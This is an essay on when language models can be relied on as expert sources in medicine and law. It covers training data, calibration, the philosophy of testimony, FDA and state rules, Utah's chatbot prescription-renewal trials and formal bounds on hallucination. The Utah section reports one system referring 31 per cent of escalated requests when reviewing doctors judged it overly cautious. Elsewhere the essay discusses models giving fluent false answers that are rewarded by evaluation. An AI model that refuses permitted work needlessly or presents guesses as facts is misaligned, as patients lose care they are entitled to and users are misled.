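# When language models can be treated as expert sources in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields

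## What a text generator is and what an expert source is

A language model is a computer system trained to assign probabilities to text. It answers a question by generating a likely continuation of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them questions they would otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant. This puts the models in an expert role, in which people act on a source's answers because they cannot easily judge the matter themselves.

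A man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks his doctor whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore back. She tells him to try paracetamol first, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of the blood-pressure drug and the two together can strain the kidneys. A language model gives him the same advice, perhaps in the same words. He cannot test either answer except by taking the tablets and waiting. His reasons for preferring one source, or accepting both, have to come from how each answer was produced and what would have caught a mistake in it, rather than from the wording.

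### How the model arrives at its answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ). After "ibuprofen can raise blood", for example, "pressure" will get most of the probability. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this a few hundred times to produce the whole reply about the sore back.

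The probabilities come from pretraining, the first training stage, in which the model learns the distribution of a large body of text. The developer runs existing documents through the model and adjusts its parameters (billions of internal numbers) to lower a penalty, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a passage x. For a single token, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the token that came next a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, so a forum post with the wrong dose in it adjusts the parameters in the same way as a page of a pharmacology textbook.

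Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that producing an answer word by word does not make it worth little. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and what matters statistically is the distribution to which training fits the model. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give a better reason for doubt in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can adjust settings to make the output more or less varied, but these only change how the program explores the probabilities. None of the settings adds a constraint for truth, so true and false continuations come from the same distribution by the same procedure.

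The contents of the training text therefore matter a good deal, but most developers do not publish them. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released Olmo 3, a family of fairly small models, together with its training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from web pages, 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs, and 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

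The term "web pages" covers many kinds of text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a different web corpus of 200 billion tokens by kind of page, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. Personal blogs were the largest category. Academic writing made up 2.7 per cent, not much more than spam and advertising. They also calculated how two common quality filters change the proportions. Health is a topic in their scheme, not a kind of page, so it overlaps with the other rows.

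| Share of the corpus, per cent | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
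| Health (topic) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter favours pages that a language model would rate as educational, which more than doubles the share of health pages. The DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and it lets through more comment threads and fiction. The good examples for Olmo 3's own quality classifier included lay explanations from a Reddit forum and logs of chatbot conversations. These are sensible proxies for clear and useful writing, but none of them involves checking facts, such as whether ibuprofen strains the kidneys.

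A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the ibuprofen question, it might produce three more questions in the style of a forum. Post-training turns the model into an assistant by shaping its answers with examples, ratings or automatic rewards. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 first on sample prompts with good answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Such a procedure is easy to write for a sum or a piece of code, but for advice about painkillers somebody has to supply a judgement or a marking scheme, and what the model learns then depends heavily on who supplied it.

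Post-training removes some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can also damage calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model from 2023, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its results closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. Calibration differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

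Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a "thinking trace", before the reply, which can make the reply more accurate. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to say, without commentary, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

The gain seems uneven, though. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, while its predecessor, which wrote no such trace, scored 0.9. On PopQA, a test of factual recall with many obscure subjects, the newer model scored lower, at 30.9 per cent against 37.2. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in more than the trace. Still, identifying an interaction between two drugs is more like remembering or looking up a fact than deriving one, so the trace may help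 less there.

With retrieval, a search component finds documents, such as a drug leaflet, and adds them to the text the model is continuing, so that they directly affect the probabilities of the answer. If the man can open and read the leaflet, he has a reason for belief that he did not have before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the system becomes "more convincing rather than more knowing", which understates this benefit. But the system can still fail to find the right leaflet or to report it correctly.

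### What stands behind the doctor's answer

A doctor has completed medical school, passed examinations and practised for years under supervision, and she holds a licence that a regulator can take away. Colleagues read her notes and can object to them, and a pharmacist may query a prescription. If her advice is negligent, the patient can sue.

An examination samples what a doctor knows on a few days, much as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) samples what a model can do. Supervised practice goes further, because a senior doctor watches her treat real patients and corrects her mistakes. Once she is practising on her own, her licence and the threat of a lawsuit give her a reason to say when she is not sure and will check.

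The patient checks almost none of this. According to an essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001), a parent taking a daughter to the doctor has confidence in the doctor's abilities and in the system that awarded the degree on the wall. On this account, much of the doctor's authority comes from that system.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, base an objection on the same idea. They argue that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person supported by institutions with a model that has no such support, so much of the difference they find was built into the comparison. On their own, people mistake correlation for cause, express badly calibrated confidence and rationalise what they already wanted to believe. Their reliability often comes from written records, replication, adversarial review and procedural checks, which catch errors that individuals miss. Cabitza and Colombo would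 compare whole practices, which on the model's side include the retrieval system, the interface, the person who reads the answer and the organisation that decides what happens next.

This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't automatically favour the model. A hospital that installs a model gets the equivalent of the doctor's surroundings only if it builds them. A person using a model alone on a phone has very little of that support.

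### Knowledge, testimony and trust

Even if the model's answer is correct and the man believes it, he may not know it, because knowledge requires more than true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. In an example that goes back to Plato, a jury that reaches a true belief through a lawyer's trickery also lacks knowledge. Something must connect the belief to the truth, such as good evidence or a reliable method, but philosophers have never agreed on exactly what.

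*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, argues that a language model's true sentences are all true by accident, as in William's case, because the system has none of the means by which people seek or validate a claim. "Accident" is a strong word for a source that might be right nearly every time on some kinds of question. The objection also concerns whether the model has knowledge, while the man with the sore back needs to know whether he has good grounds to believe its answer.

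Someone who believes what he is told relies on testimony, the philosophers' term for one party telling another something, in or out of court. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or medicine comes from testimony. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept it as an important source of knowledge but disagree about when and how it works. Some hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while others hold that he may believe what people tell him unless something counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out both positions and gives an example of why an expert's word counts for more. You can learn that a shrub is poison oak from a neighbour who knows a little botany, but your belief seems better supported if the speaker has a doctorate in plant biology and studies that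 species. Both sides of the debate had in mind human speakers who could vouch for what they said.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform, while trusting someone also means depending on their good will. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will toward them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point using the example of an alarm clock.

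Good will may not be what separates trust from reliance. People trust strangers without assuming they have much of it, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting him. Later writers have also sharpened the distinction, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of them for keeping Baier's "betrayed" while ignoring her "or at least let down". The milder phrase suits medicine, where a doctor who forgets to ask about blood-pressure tablets has let her patient down, though few would call it betrayal.

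"Reliance" is the right word for a language model because the model has made the man no commitment that it could break, although its developer or the hospital that offers it to him may have. The model differs less from the doctor in this respect than it might seem. If the essay in The Hedgehog Review is right, patients' confidence in their doctors is itself mostly confidence in a system. With either a model or a doctor, the man needs adequate grounds for relying on the answer, and reliance with such grounds can be called warranted reliance. Whether his reliance is warranted depends on those grounds, not on whether the particular answer turns out to be right.

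### The mismatch

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to text that people wrote, and post-training then rewards it for answers that raters or automatic checks approve. Evidence that the answers are good comes from tests of the resulting model, though developers also use tests earlier. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, trained many tiny models on different mixtures of text and chose the mixture they predicted would score best on a set of benchmark tasks. An expert source is one whose word a person can act on without redoing the work. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the next, since likely text can be false and a model that scores well on tests can still give a particular patient wrong advice about a prescription.

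Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat the mismatch as nearly decisive. They use the term Epistemia for the condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something no one has judged. The danger is real, but it does not follow that the answers are unreliable. Where informed people have written a great deal about a subject and mostly got it right, the likely continuation will usually be true. Large models seldom get facts wrong when their training text repeats them often, as with Einstein's birthday, an example from Kalai and colleagues. Cabitza and Colombo add that a telescope does not perceive and a database does not remember as a person does, yet both serve knowledge well within practices that control their inputs and let people challenge their outputs. The training objective is a reason to check how often the answers are true, but it cannot replace that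 check.

A hospital, a law firm or a careful patient therefore has several judgements to make, and each depends on the ones before it. The first is why they want the model in the role, since the alternative may be a specialist or nobody. The second is what training guarantees about the truth of the model's answers, and what a benchmark score adds to that. If the score looks good enough, they must decide how high the model's confidence has to be before it answers, and how to check its answers against their sources. They then need trials with the people who will use the model, because users can misread a correct answer. With those results, they can consider the philosophical questions of whether a reliable answer gives its user knowledge, and how much weight it deserves beside the user's own judgement or their doctor's.

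## Why language models are given expert roles

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a language model should first write down who will read the answers, what the seller claims for the model, what harm a wrong answer would cause, and what the reader would do without the model. The table lists these details for the man with the sore back, a general practitioner (GP) with a puzzling test result, and a worker without a lawyer who is suing a former employer in US federal court for unpaid overtime.

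| | Patient | GP | Worker without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the answer | Someone who cannot judge it | A doctor who knows medicine but not this specialty | Someone who cannot judge it, then a judge and an opposing lawyer who can |
| What the seller claims | General health information | Support for a decision that stays with the doctor | General information, not legal advice |
| What an error costs | Strained kidneys or raised blood pressure, perhaps unnoticed for weeks | Wrong or late treatment for a patient who never sees the answer | A lost claim, or a penalty for citing invented cases |
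| What happens without the model | He reads the leaflet, asks a pharmacist or takes the tablets anyway | She asks a specialist and waits, or looks it up | She finds a legal aid clinic, files something herself or gives up |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. If a pharmacist is ten minutes away, the model has to be about as good as a pharmacist, but at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is available, it only has to be better than a guess. The worker may have nobody else to ask, but advice can still be worse than none if it displaces something she would have got right. The time limit for a federal overtime claim is normally two years, and three only if the employer broke the law wilfully. A model that mentions only the three years could lead her to file too late, when without that advice she might have gone to a legal aid clinic in the first month.

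### How many people use them

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that GPs had sent to specialists. Its 2026 revision states that 66 per cent of American physicians currently use language models. The figure probably comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey that asked about AI of any kind, not just language models. In that survey, reported in Henry's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (2025), 66 per cent of nearly 1,200 doctors said in 2024 that they used AI for at least one of 15 tasks. Twenty-one per cent used it for notes, charts or billing codes, but only 13 per cent used it to summarise research and standards of care, and 12 per cent to help with diagnosis.

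Use has grown since. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of physicians use AI at work, based on a survey of nearly 1,700 doctors in January and February 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 39 per cent now use AI to summarise research and standards of care, triple the share in 2024. This is the task closest to an expert role, although the survey again covers AI in general.

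Patients can also choose a model themselves, without a hospital. Hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI added Health in ChatGPT, a space where users can share their medical records. A model that can read the man's records might notice the lisinopril even if he forgets to mention it. This changes the model's role, because its answer is then about him, and "general health information" no longer describes it very well.

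Doctors seem to make a similar distinction. The AMA found that they generally support patients' use of AI for general questions about health and medication, but nearly half strongly oppose its use to interpret radiology or pathology results.

### What drives adoption

Language models do very well on tests of medical knowledge and on difficult diagnostic puzzles, and Wu and colleagues name these results as one reason the models have spread among doctors. Strong results can also lead to an expert role, as happened with Doctronic, an American company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. In a study the company released in July 2025, its system, which runs on a language model, reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99 per cent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these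 results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed officials in Utah, who announced a trial in January 2026.

The study is limited evidence for the trial, because diagnosing a new patient is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug. The two percentages are also odd together, since in nearly a fifth of the cases the treatment plan must have matched even though the diagnosis did not. Perhaps the same treatment suited both diagnoses, or the study used a loose standard for a match.

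Models are also cheap and fast. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, which also has a trial in Utah, charges from $4.99 a month for acne prescriptions. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's cofounder Matt Pavelle says that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Even if he is right, his figures are a poor guide to how many lives a renewal service could save, because he counts being unable to afford the drug itself as "friction".

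Human experts are often scarce. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, identifies provider shortages and cost as the problems the trial addresses. The GP has a similar difficulty when she writes to a specialist, because she must treat the patient while she waits for a reply.

Language models are useful partly because they are fluent, which has little to do with accuracy. A patient reading a drug leaflet has to find the parts that apply to him, while a model answers his question in his own words and takes follow-up questions. But training makes false answers as polished as true ones, so a hospital manager who tries a few questions in a sales demonstration can be impressed without learning how often the answers are right.

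These attractions matter more when the alternative is no advice. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37 per cent of the consultations that Wu and colleagues examined, though a doctor had thought every case worth asking a specialist about.

### Disclaimers, usage policies and licences

A company can offer a model for these purposes before anyone has shown that it is reliable for them, largely because contracts and regulations make someone else responsible for its answers. Professionals used disclaimers to shift responsibility long before language models existed. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley on new American rules for medical software, ends with a notice that it is not legal advice, that AI may have helped to produce it, and that readers should not act on it, although some will do so anyway.

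Developers also set rules for how their models may be used. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A start-up that sells an AI legal adviser without a lawyer's involvement would break such a rule. It is much less clear how the rule applies to a worker who types in the facts of her own overtime claim.

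If she files what the model wrote, the court will hold her responsible. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The disclaimer and the rule leave her to check the model's arguments, although she is the person least able to do so.

Whether a disclaimer protects a developer in court is a separate question. CBS News has also covered a man who sued OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice. The plaintiff in such a case still has to show what the model told the user, that the user reasonably relied on it and that it caused the harm.

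American states have begun to restrict what companies can offer or imply. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 489, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed human professional is giving the care or advice. Illinois prohibited the use of AI in therapeutic decision-making in August 2025, and Maine has since reserved therapy for licensed professionals, as Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026) report. Such laws work best against products marketed as therapists or doctors, and probably do less about a general chatbot that a lonely person starts to use as one.

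### Rules that rely on a professional's review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but in 2016 Congress exempted certain tools that support clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
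- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that meets all four is not a device, and its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. For a question like the man's, whether the software is a device depends largely on who reads the answer. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that lets a professional enter several drug names and see the known interactions, so software that warns the GP about lisinopril and ibuprofen can fall outside the rules for devices. Software that gives the same warning to the patient meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce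 the rules against products it considers low-risk.

Each condition also depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so the seller's claims about a model help determine which rules apply.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. According to Cooley, the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation to avoid enforcement of the device rules. The agency now does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program may, for instance, name a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the changes as a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior review.

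The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient information. This advice suits a risk calculator with a dozen inputs better than a language model. A description of several trillion tokens of mostly web text would not help the GP decide whether a particular recommendation is sound. Retrieval comes closer to what the FDA wants, because she can open the guideline the answer draws on.

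Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking or to fail to act because the machine did not prompt action. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support, but the concern doesn't depend on it, because researchers have since studied doctors using language models directly.

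The rules may change again. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A reference tool for the GP would rank low for independence, and a chatbot that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy would rank high.

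In the consultation, hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust.

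The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed its main requirements (Cooley, 2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside other products from 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). One reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards to work from before the duties begin. A European hospital that buys a model in December 2026 therefore can't treat compliance with these requirements as evidence of quality, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

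### Utah's prescription trials

Utah has tried another route by waiving rules for selected companies and observing the results. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements for Doctronic and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The agreement, dated 6 January 2026, allows Doctronic's system to renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for up to 90 days at a time if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. The system may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances.

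The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions. The patient confirms his identity on a website, and the chatbot asks about his prescriptions and medical history. It checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that the prescription is valid. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers him to one of the company's doctors.

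For the time being, a doctor also approves every renewal. In the second phase of the trial the company will check 10 per cent of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample. Seven months in, the trial was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare gives the results for the first five months:

| What the system did | Share of requests | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
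| Recommended renewal | 72 per cent | 91 per cent agreement |
| Passed the request to a clinician | 28 per cent | 69 per cent agreement; in the other 31 per cent, they found it overly cautious |

The company also reports a higher figure, 97 per cent, for the share of cases in which either the first doctor or a second one thought the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the system's favour because a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had not approved it, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, to see how many the first had approved too easily. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

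Utah officials have found some reassurance in the data. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the trial, records no serious safety incidents. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support for several languages and more thorough questions about medical history.

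Doctronic's other cofounder, Adam Oskowitz, says that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That may well help patients, but the agreement rates from the first phase would then come from an earlier version of the system.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and the state and the board have since formed a joint working group. The *JAMA Health Forum* commentary found meaningful safeguards in the trial but, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, pointed to limited evidence before launch and unresolved questions about who is accountable.

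Utah set stricter terms for a later trial with Legion, a company whose system renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and their agreement rate with the system must exceed 98 per cent. For the next 1,000 requests, which physicians review after the prescriptions are sent, the threshold is 99 per cent. The system must also hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement on first review would be well below Legion's 98 per cent threshold, although the two trials may count agreement differently.

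*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three more trials that Utah added in October 2026. One covers refills, and another covers care plans for pelvic floor therapy. In the third, Nolla Health's system writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Utah officials have about 40 more proposals to consider. One long-term idea in their slides is to license an AI system somewhat as a state licenses a doctor, with training evaluated by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement. The system would then have some of the training and oversight that make a doctor's advice worth acting on.

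### Can the professional do the reviewing?

The case for deploying language models in expert roles is that many people can't get expert help when they need it. Patients run out of tablets, GPs wait for specialists, and many people go to court without a lawyer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It represents developers as well as health systems, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but such delays do harm patients. Deployment also provides evidence that examinations can't, such as whether patients who renew prescriptions through a chatbot keep taking their tablets. A trial like Utah's can find this out, provided that someone independent collects the results and the state is willing to stop the trial.

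In most other places, the safeguard is the professional who reviews the answer. Wu and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They note that models' answers don't reliably show when they are uncertain, yet developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. The GP asked about the test result because she did not know what to do. She can catch a recommendation that contradicts something she knows, but she is less likely to notice a missing test that only a specialist would think of, because nothing on the screen prompts her to check for it. Omissions made up more than four-fifths of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests.

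Proper review also takes up some of the time the model is supposed to save. Suppose the GP would need twenty minutes to look up the answer herself, but can read the model's answer in one minute and check it in fifteen. She saves four minutes. A hospital that plans for her to save nineteen is assuming that she will not check the answer, even if its policy requires her to.

Careful review becomes harder to sustain as the system gets more accurate. If one answer in a hundred contains a serious error, a doctor who approves everything will be right ninety-nine times, and she will have no sign that she has stopped reviewing. She may also lose the skill to review answers. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88 per cent of doctors were concerned about loss of skills, particularly among those with ten years or less in practice. Utah requires companies to record when reviewers disagree with the system, so that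 officials can look for a pattern. A hospital that leaves the checking to each GP at the end of a clinic, and keeps no such record, will not find out whether the GPs are checking.

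## What training does and does not guarantee about truth

The model is more likely to be wrong about some things than others, and the way developers train models explains much of the pattern. The GP can therefore check its answers most carefully where errors are likely, instead of checking everything with equal care.

Kalai and colleagues give the most developed explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. They published it in September 2025 and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026. They prove that pretraining would lead a model to produce some hallucinations even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof shows that a model that is bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones must also be bad at writing valid ones.

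### Writing compared with marking

Each plausible statement on a subject belongs either to V, the set of valid statements, or to E, the set of errors. A base model (one that has been pretrained but not post-trained) gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E, which is the chance that the next statement it produces is false.

The same model can also mark statements. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. The model passes a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Its misclassification rate, mis, is the share of items it marks wrongly. They prove that

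err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

where the last two terms are corrections. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model passes a tenth of the errors. It gave each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they take up more than a tenth of what it writes. Suppose it also rejects a tenth of the genuine statements. Then a tenth of the training text consists of statements to which the model gives low probabilities. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its own writing consists of low-probability statements too. Nearly all of that is false, because there are too few valid statements to account for much of it. So about a fifth of its writing is false, although it marked only a tenth of the test wrongly.

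The correction |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, and it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other correction, δ, measures calibration at a single probability threshold, 1/|E|. The model gives some statements a probability above this threshold, and δ is the gap between their share of the model's writing and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap because rescaling the probabilities to reduce it would lower the training penalty, and a well-trained model should have little room left for that improvement.

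A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text is a good test of the formula. The best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and its misclassification rate (mis) is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7 per cent.

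### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and for a set of them they prove a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the whole training set. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

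The singleton rate estimates how much the training text has left out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads a thousand mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. The next mention then has roughly a 20 per cent chance of concerning somebody new. Training tells the model nothing about a new person's birthday, so the date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training, and no method of marking answers right or wrong can beat a coin toss. Marking therefore fails on half of the missing share, and doubling that error gives the whole share, roughly 20 per cent in this example.

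The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps this inequality. Its supplement proves the inequality and also proves that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate. In the birthday example, sr = 0.20, |E| = 364 and δ = 0.

| | N = 1 million | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
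| Subtract 2/|E| | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| Error rate is at least | 0.077 | 0.180 |
| A calibrated model can achieve at most | 0.212 | 0.201 |

The third row is a margin for chance, since a small sample may contain an unusual number of singletons. The figure for a million examples is lower because the proof guarantees less about a smaller sample, not because a model with less training data makes fewer mistakes. With 100 million examples the margin almost disappears, and the two limits approach 20 per cent.

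That 20 per cent is a share of answers, weighted by how often each question comes up in text like the training text, so a question about Albert Einstein counts for far more than one about a retired plumber. The theorem does not imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong, since the calibrated model in the supplement's proof memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and makes all its errors on people it has never seen. Real models probably forget some of the singletons too, which adds to the total.

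Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. It stayed well below the singleton rate because calibration also got worse, which the theorem accounts for through δ. They then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent. The method also worked on larger models fine-tuned on short biographies, although across all their experiments the reduction was statistically significant in only six of eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and the result suggests that doing so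 may increase hallucination.

### From birthdays to drug interactions

A rare drug reaction, like a birthday, can be impossible to infer from other facts. Suppose a single case report describes a patient on an uncommon epilepsy drug who reacted badly to one antibiotic, and the chemistry of the two drugs gave no reason to expect it. A GP asks which of a hundred antibiotics to avoid. If the training text held a million statements of this kind, and 30 per cent of them appeared only once, the bound would be 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.12, or about 0.16. A calibrated base model would then get at least 16 per cent of such questions wrong.

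The bound is much weaker if she asks whether two particular drugs interact. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so 2/|E| equals 2 and the formula gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing. Most interactions are also less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, drugs that the same liver enzyme breaks down can interfere with each other, and a model that has learned this can predict a possible interaction that nobody has written about.

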